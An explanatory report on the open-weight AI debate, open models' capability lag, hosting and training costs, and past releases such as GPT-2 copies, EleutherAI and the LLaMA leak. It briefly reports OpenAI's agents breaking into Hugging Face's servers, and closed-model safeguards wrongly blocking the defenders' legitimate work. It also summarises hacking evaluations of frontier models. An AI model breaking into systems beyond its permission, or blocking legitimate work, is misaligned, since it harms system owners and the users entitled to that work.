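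Small actors may be among those who gain most from wide access. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. An expert laboratory would have found it anyway, and a complete beginner cannot use it. A capable model could help more beginners apply such knowledge.

The two sides in the debate over open weights differ most on biology. Amodei, in a statement for Anthropic in July 2026, worries that capable models could let people weaponise pandemic viruses quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs more than knowledge, and that governments can tighten control over the supplies now. These claims are compatible. If defence after an outbreak is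 slow, the best chance to stop an attack is earlier, when the attacker is trying to buy supplies, and a stronger AI model may not be the most useful tool for stopping that purchase.

### Concentrated power and hidden use

Even if restrictions reduced the number of attacks, they might cause a worse problem. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than they can make a harmless computer or pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, while people inside the company keep access to the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those insiders would gain a great advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them. Criminals would try to steal the model, and ambitious people would try to get jobs that give access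 to it.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI, mainly by holding them liable for harm, and would require safety checks before anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. Liability would do little to deter an anonymous hobbyist who could never pay for the damage, let alone a terrorist. Howard also argues that protecting equipment such as DNA printers would be less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar position.

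In 2015 Alexander gave little weight to the worry about concentrated power. He expected governments to break up or regulate a company that became too strong, and he thought even rule by a corporation would be far better than human extinction. By 2026 he was more sympathetic to the worry, and described open weights as the only way for AI to belong fully to its user. The investor David Sacks makes a more hostile version of this objection. Fortune (2026) reports his charge that Amodei's strategy is "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. If he is right, Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate the danger, but the danger could still be real.

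Restrictions may also push people to use AI where nobody can monitor them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and foreign providers. Poorer countries would suffer most, because few of them have the hardware to train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI uses.

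The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show people evading rules, but not that attackers became more numerous or harder to catch. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model for harmful purposes and the authorities cannot see 100 of them. If a restriction cuts the total to 200 but drives them all into hiding, the number of hidden users doubles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the 900 visible users the authorities would have stopped.

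Gomes prefers to let weights circulate and to build checks into the chips that run them. Such chips would have to be widespread before the checks did much good, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are difficulties. Kapoor and Narayanan object more broadly to relying on any single point of control, because one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. They prefer to strengthen many defences at once but admit that the American government has been slow to do this. They therefore accept some modest limits on release if these give defenders more time.

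### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at launch (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 three days later (PPC Land) and about 270 in an August copy.

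The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because defenders need models about as good as the attackers'. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders may be unable to detect a fault in those models. Open models let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

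An incident earlier that month supports part of this case. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the hosting site Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged some of its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded that the incident counted against keeping AI models closed. It does show that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency. But a developer could also solve that problem by giving known defenders a less restricted version in advance, so the incident is weaker evidence for giving the weights to everyone.

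Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign. Many other signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from free models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow. The letter gives no measurements to support its safety claims, so they need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's claims.

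Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

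Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wanted China to take part. The tests would replace guesses about attackers and defenders with evidence about particular models. He did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If failing meant the developer could not publish the model, the policy would in practice ban the most capable open models and allow the rest. Alexander noticed a similar gap, because Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

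### Waiting for a warning

Alexander is neutral on open weights. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives their developers time to see a danger coming. He also thinks democracies rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one. He therefore argues that campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as a hostile superintelligence that hides its intentions until it can win. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and governments to step in long before the internet collapses.

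Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, though less confidently. Most past attacks by individuals and small groups killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack at the earlier stage would lead governments to act. He acknowledges that this warning might not come, because attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. If attempts came once every two years on average, and AI took one year to pass from the mild stage to the extreme one, the chance of an attempt in between would be only 39%. But he thinks AI would probably make attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone might be enough warning.

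A ban after the first disaster would also leave existing copies in circulation. This matters less if governments act while public models are only slightly dangerous, and much more if the first attack comes after those models have become more dangerous.

The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a rough guess that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had that ability. Most of this figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the full estimate requires an increase of about 0.3 points, or deadlier pandemics. The author stresses that the estimate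 is very uncertain.

The author still thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers can study open weights in ways that closed services do not allow, and the author believes this would reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. This conclusion depends heavily on the author's estimate that AI has roughly a 30% chance of taking over. Someone who thinks that risk is small, or that companies could give researchers enough access without publishing weights, should reach the opposite conclusion. The author does not campaign for such releases because of the number of people they would likely kill.

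The author expects the balance to change as models improve. Open release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help. It would also become more dangerous once they could help design new biological weapons. One commenter doubted the benefits of open release even before then, because safety researchers seemed to work mostly with small models and make little use of the largest open ones. If so, developers could publish small models and hold back the largest without losing much of the research the author hopes for.

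## How fast frontier capability reaches ordinary users

In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The largest open-weight models still need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent the hardware. A small actor may be unable to train such a model from scratch for another three to ten years.

### Measuring the lag

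Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark. The next wait was shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the first really capable open-weight model of this type.

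Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI had found an average of three months in an earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

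The "not clearly better" standard is lenient toward open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times, using a different random sample of the benchmark results each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model to have a higher best-estimate score, the average lag would have been six months.

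Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, five months earlier. After an open-weight launch like this, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a comparison made on launch day shows the lag at its shortest.

The average gap in ability was 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. The gap therefore looks larger when measured by one company's progress than by the frontier's, which moves faster because different companies take turns leading.

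When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI gave the five fields equal weight. It used a method from school exams that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

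DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it similar to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a simpler calculation and found a shorter lag. It took an index of current benchmarks and identified the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

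### Hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open-weight models' lag in hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded person with little knowledge of security to ones that normally take ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

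AISI also asked the models to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company.

The two tests together give AISI's range of four to seven months. The range was six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so defenders now have less time to prepare. AISI thinks its setup may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon an open-weight model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5,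 two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has recorded.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows that a model can match the frontier at one task and be well behind at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). The British and American institutes then jointly tested its hacking ability, and the results were much less impressive.

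*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. Models score points for how far they get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

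On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it access. They did not express the results as a lag in months, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in CAISI's record since early 2025, Chinese and American models have both improved and the Chinese ones have stayed behind.

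Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two months later, an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking ability. A two-week delay adds little to that lag.

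These comparisons leave out one advantage of open-weight models for an attacker. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public can use them only with those safeguards on. An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse or report them and a weaker one that probably will not. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

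GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows weak safeguards but does not measure the lag in biological ability. The lag probably differs from field to field. The Singapore Consensus, a 2026 statement of research priorities in AI safety, puts it at three to twelve months, depending on the capability (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

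### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, 2023 to October 2025 | Best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
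| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the difference in general ability comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was about as good as closed models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which outsiders cannot see. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results, so it could not have chosen benchmarks to make the model look bad.

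DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by more on a private programming test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which preceded both.

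A likely reason is that developers tune their models to do well on public benchmarks. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's four-month estimate would give a gap of nearly eight months.

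The post also mentions an opposite error, which makes the gap look too large. Researchers who want to keep a benchmark private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and a model scores lower if the host runs it badly. This error does not explain CAISI's results, because CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Its estimates of six and eight months are therefore better evidence about general ability than the estimates of three or four.

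It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general lag at four to eight months, and said it had narrowed over two years. A difference of a month or two is smaller than the variation between methods of measuring the lag.

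Closed developers may also be further ahead than these figures show. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Even a constant lag in months can hide a widening gap in ability, because models improve more in four months when progress is faster.

### Running a model at home or on rented machines

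Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China (2026), and a machine that runs it needs enough memory to hold them all. Storing each weight less precisely saves memory but reduces the model's quality somewhat. Even heavily compressed, at four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fill 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and the model would need extra memory while running. At eight bits, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights would fill 88 cards.

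Many large models use only a small part of their weights at any moment. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, for instance, has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion at a time. This design produces answers faster and with less computation, but the machine still has to hold all the weights in memory.

Few individuals own 44 graphics cards or know how to make them work together, but hosting companies run open-weight models for customers and charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one full attempt at its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

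On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task, while Opus 4.5, released only five months earlier, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. This gap is not a reliable measure of how much computing costs fell in those months, because different companies set the two prices and each price includes the seller's profit. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks and more expensive on the other two.

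Money is therefore a weak barrier to using these models, even for serious hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Renting hardware leaves a trace, because the host bills the customer and may be able to see what the model is doing. A person who wants to avoid that has to own the hardware, which at present means using a much smaller model.

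Small models are improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

At that rate, a model of Kimi K3's quality would fit on a single 32-gigabyte card in about 20 months. If the size needed fell only threefold a year, it would take nearly three and a half years. The slower rate may be more accurate for difficult abilities, because Puri's tenfold fall applies to a modest score on a leaderboard where the best model averaged 52%. Puri also accepts that developers may have fitted small models to the benchmarks, in which case their scores overstate how well they perform in use.

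Puri also estimated the hardware needed for several kinds of crime and manipulation, including disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and fake images. He took the scale of each campaign from a real case and measured the computing power that models with fewer than 30 billion weights would need to produce the same amount of material. A single older data-centre chip or a powerful Apple desktop could handle most of the campaigns, and ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle all of them.

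Puri's results are strong evidence of what it takes to produce the text, sound and pictures for these campaigns, but weak evidence that the campaigns would succeed. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry them out. None of the campaigns involved building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. A home computer may already be enough for fraud and fakery, but the best open-weight models for the abilities that worry governments most are still too large to run on one.

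### When could a small actor train one?

How soon a small actor could afford to train today's frontier models depends on cheaper chips and better methods (called algorithmic efficiency), the two trends that Pilz and colleagues described.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is hard to measure, because different pairs of models in Epoch AI's data give very different results. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and took about a sixth of the computing to train. That implies efficiency improved nearly threefold a year, or somewhat more allowing for the higher score. But Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from June 2024, came within about two points of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with roughly one forty-ninth of the computing, which implies an improvement of almost fiftyfold a year.

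Comparing models released only months apart gives implausible rates of improvement. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of several thousand in a year. Most of the difference between the two models must come from something other than three months of general progress. One company may have been less efficient than the other, or used compute on abilities that the benchmarks do not cover. If a developer used distillation, the training figure also leaves out the compute used for the teacher model.

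Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and a small actor can spend $1,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000. If it falls by the same factor r every year, the number of years is:

years = log(100,000) ÷ log(r)

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 4.2 |
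| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.8 |

A start-up with $1 million to spend would have to wait only about one to four years before it could afford to match a frontier model. Costs have already fallen far enough for hobbyists to cheaply remake GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019.

The table assumes that the cost keeps falling at the same rate, which is doubtful for several reasons. The comparisons above cover cost reductions of less than a hundredfold, so extending them to a hundred thousandfold is a guess. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs and not help someone with $1,000. Large developers pay for much of the research behind these gains and keep some of it secret. A small actor would also need suitable data and the skill to avoid failed runs, which the price of computing doesn't include.

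Distillation and AI systems that speed up the search for better methods could both shorten the wait. But a model that is cheap to train may still be expensive to use if it has to reason for a long time over each problem. A small actor could then afford to train the model but not to run it long enough to use all of its abilities.

If training runs keep growing at their recent rate, large developers will also have much stronger models by the time a 2026 model costs $1,000 to train. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, though it labels the second figure speculative. If both are right, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year.

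For now the calculation has little practical importance, because people can download capable models instead of training them. It would matter if developers stopped publishing their best models. The lag is only a few months because a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish theirs. Some developers have already become more selective. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, introduced in April 2026, only through its own servers, and Alibaba has also withheld the weights of some of its strongest Qwen models. The Wire China argued after Kimi K3's release that China may now need to limit open-weight AI, although President Xi Jinping had encouraged open-source development the day after the launch. If all the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models, newer capabilities could take years to reach small actors.

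## What small groups have released so far

Small groups have released language models since 2019, when students recreated one that OpenAI was holding back. Others have since altered published models, shared leaked weights and built agents on large companies' models. Most of these releases took only a handful of people, but most also depended on somebody else's money, computers or earlier work.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

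OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects it wrote reasonable passages about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published a much smaller version with 124 million weights, but not the training data or training code.

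OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the dangers. It then published larger versions in stages, one with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers at four outside institutions studied how people might misuse the model and how well software could detect its writing.

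The plan could work only if everyone else who could build the model also held it back. Shevlane's doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains why this was hard to arrange. Hundreds of organisations publish AI research, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Earlier papers had described most of the methods, and the training text came from public websites. Renting the computers would have cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

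Many groups cooperated anyway. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs both withheld their larger models, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI partly released Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought secrecy was more dangerous than release, because researchers needed the strongest text generators to learn how to detect their output. He sent the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. The team also published its training code, which two students at Brown University soon used.

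### One student who held back and two who published

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who distrusted authority, assumed that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 out of greed. He set out to recreate it, though he had never used the main software or the type of chip that this required. The project took him about 200 hours during a university vacation, and he estimated that OpenAI's published code supplied 80% of what he needed.

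Computing power was a bigger obstacle than skill. A Google programme gave researchers free use of its AI chips, but the ones Leahy received had too little memory, and he had mostly given up. When Google's staff asked him for feedback, he told them what he was trying to build, and they offered him a much larger machine. He estimated that the computing he used was worth about $43,000.

On 6 June 2019 Leahy (2019) announced that he had reproduced the full model. He planned to publish it unless someone changed his mind. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, who described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

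He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that the precedent mattered more because the developers of later, more dangerous systems would need to work without pressure to rush. Leahy agreed at once, and on 13 June announced he would not release the model.

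Leahy's decision is close to the remedy Bostrom and colleagues recommend for the unilateralist's curse, since he deferred to other people's judgement while still doubting that this release was dangerous. But those people could reach him only because he had announced his plan in advance. He had also misjudged the model he was about to publish, in this case by greatly overestimating its abilities. Zellers believed that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained it on too little text.

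In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown, published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. They were 23 and 24, according to The New Economy's *AI program that can imitate Shakespeare replicated by two graduates*. Their announcement, *OpenGPT-2*, says that neither had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code and, like OpenAI, collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their model generally predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 but better than the largest version OpenAI had published by then. The announcement reports no tests of how people might misuse the model.

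The students argued that so many people could reproduce GPT-2 that holding back their own copy would protect nobody. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by other language models. They had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's researchers and received no reply. But they did not tell OpenAI's policy staff about the release, so nobody there had a chance to argue for waiting, as Clark had done with Leahy.

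One training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but the students trained ten models and used about $500,000 worth of computing. The first model was the best, but they could not have known that in advance.

Google supplied this computing free as well. At the time, training a large language model was much easier on Google's chips than on those of its competitor NVIDIA, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted research papers to demonstrate this. He said Google's staff asked the students to release the model quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

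Google could have refused to help either project, but that might only have delayed them. Gokaslan said he had a friend at a start-up with unused Google credits, and that a patient person could have trained one model for under $10,000 in a little over a month. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, CTRL, which let users specify the style of the text more easily. Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2.

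The episode fits the unilateralist's curse. Persuading Leahy did not prevent a release, because several other groups could still publish.

### What harm followed, and what GPT-2 costs now

When OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2, though it accepted that it could not know of every threat. The students' copy had been available for less than three months, so this is little evidence of its long-term effects.

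The copy of GPT-2 probably added little to the existing risk. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible GPT-2's writing was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version OpenAI had already published in August scored 6.72.

GPT-2 could be deliberately misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Such misuse would also have been hard to notice, even though OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's output. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones.

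OpenAI's caution influenced other large companies for a time. Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights in January 2020, and Microsoft withheld a model with 17 billion soon afterwards. Neither decision affected people who could build such models themselves, and GPT-2 has since become very cheap to remake.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), calculates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced it in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026 he needed about three hours and $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. By March, *nanochat* (2025), his free program for training small models, could do this in two hours for $48, or about $15 on spare capacity that hosting companies sell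 at a discount.

The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, based on Karpathy's January figures. The model that now costs $48 is very weak by current standards, and Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

### EleutherAI's volunteers

About a year after deciding not to publish his copy of GPT-2, Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, a group that aimed to reproduce and publish GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor. The group began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, an online chat service. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, and some people with no research experience were leading projects within weeks.

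EleutherAI published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Biderman, one of the group's researchers, says in a statement on the US Senate's website that three of its models were each the world's largest open-source language model when they came out.

EleutherAI needed more than two people and an ordinary computer to build its language model GPT-NeoX-20B. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 authors, and *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, reports that the group trained the model on twelve specialised servers. The cloud company CoreWeave, Google's research programme and Stability AI were among those that donated money or computing to EleutherAI. The model appeared more than a year and a half after GPT-3 and had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

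EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper about it, because the paper showed that building such a model was fairly simple for anyone with enough money. The group reasoned that if volunteers could do it in their free time with donated computing, almost anyone could. It also wanted researchers without large budgets to be able to study these models before more dangerous ones appeared. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper to produce whether or not EleutherAI released a model.

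The first argument is persuasive for states and large companies but weaker for small actors. A lone criminal could not have assembled 17 skilled researchers or persuaded several companies to donate computing power. By publishing the weights, EleutherAI gave such people something they could not have made themselves. But GPT-3 had been in use for some time without causing a disaster, so the group had good reason to think a smaller model would not cause one either.

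EleutherAI accepted that this reasoning had a limit and said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. It tested GPT-NeoX-20B on language, mathematics and general knowledge, and discussed the risks of release in the paper. But Phang and colleagues admit that the group could not examine its everyday public discussions as carefully as its major releases. Its donors, who could have withdrawn their computers, were the only outsiders with much power to stop a project.

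### An altered model and a leaked one

In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher published the weights of GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had made the model by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He had also used it to post thousands of messages on the same board without telling users that a program was writing them.

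Kilcher had tested the model on standard benchmarks, and it did better than the original GPT-J on one that measures truthfulness. That benchmark doesn't measure how much abuse a model produces. Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan and then blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded copies. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher's actions. There was little sign of serious harm beyond the abusive posts, which appeared on a board already full of them.

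Kilcher needed far less computing than EleutherAI because he started from a model that was already trained. He said he meant the project as an experiment and a prank, but he knew the model would insult people and let it do so, which puts the case between malice and carelessness. Hugging Face could act only after he had uploaded the weights.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 took even less work. Meta announced four models on 24 February, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those already downloaded.

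Meta had paid to train the LLaMA models and had tested them for bias and abusive language, so the leaker only distributed them. Within weeks, hobbyists had adapted the smaller versions to run on ordinary laptops. A team at Stanford University turned the smallest one into a chatbot for less than $600. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June, complaining that it had not done enough to prevent misuse, but in July the company openly published a successor, Llama 2.

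Only Meta could reliably have prevented the leak, and its best opportunity came before it sent the weights to a large number of applicants, any of whom could pass them on.

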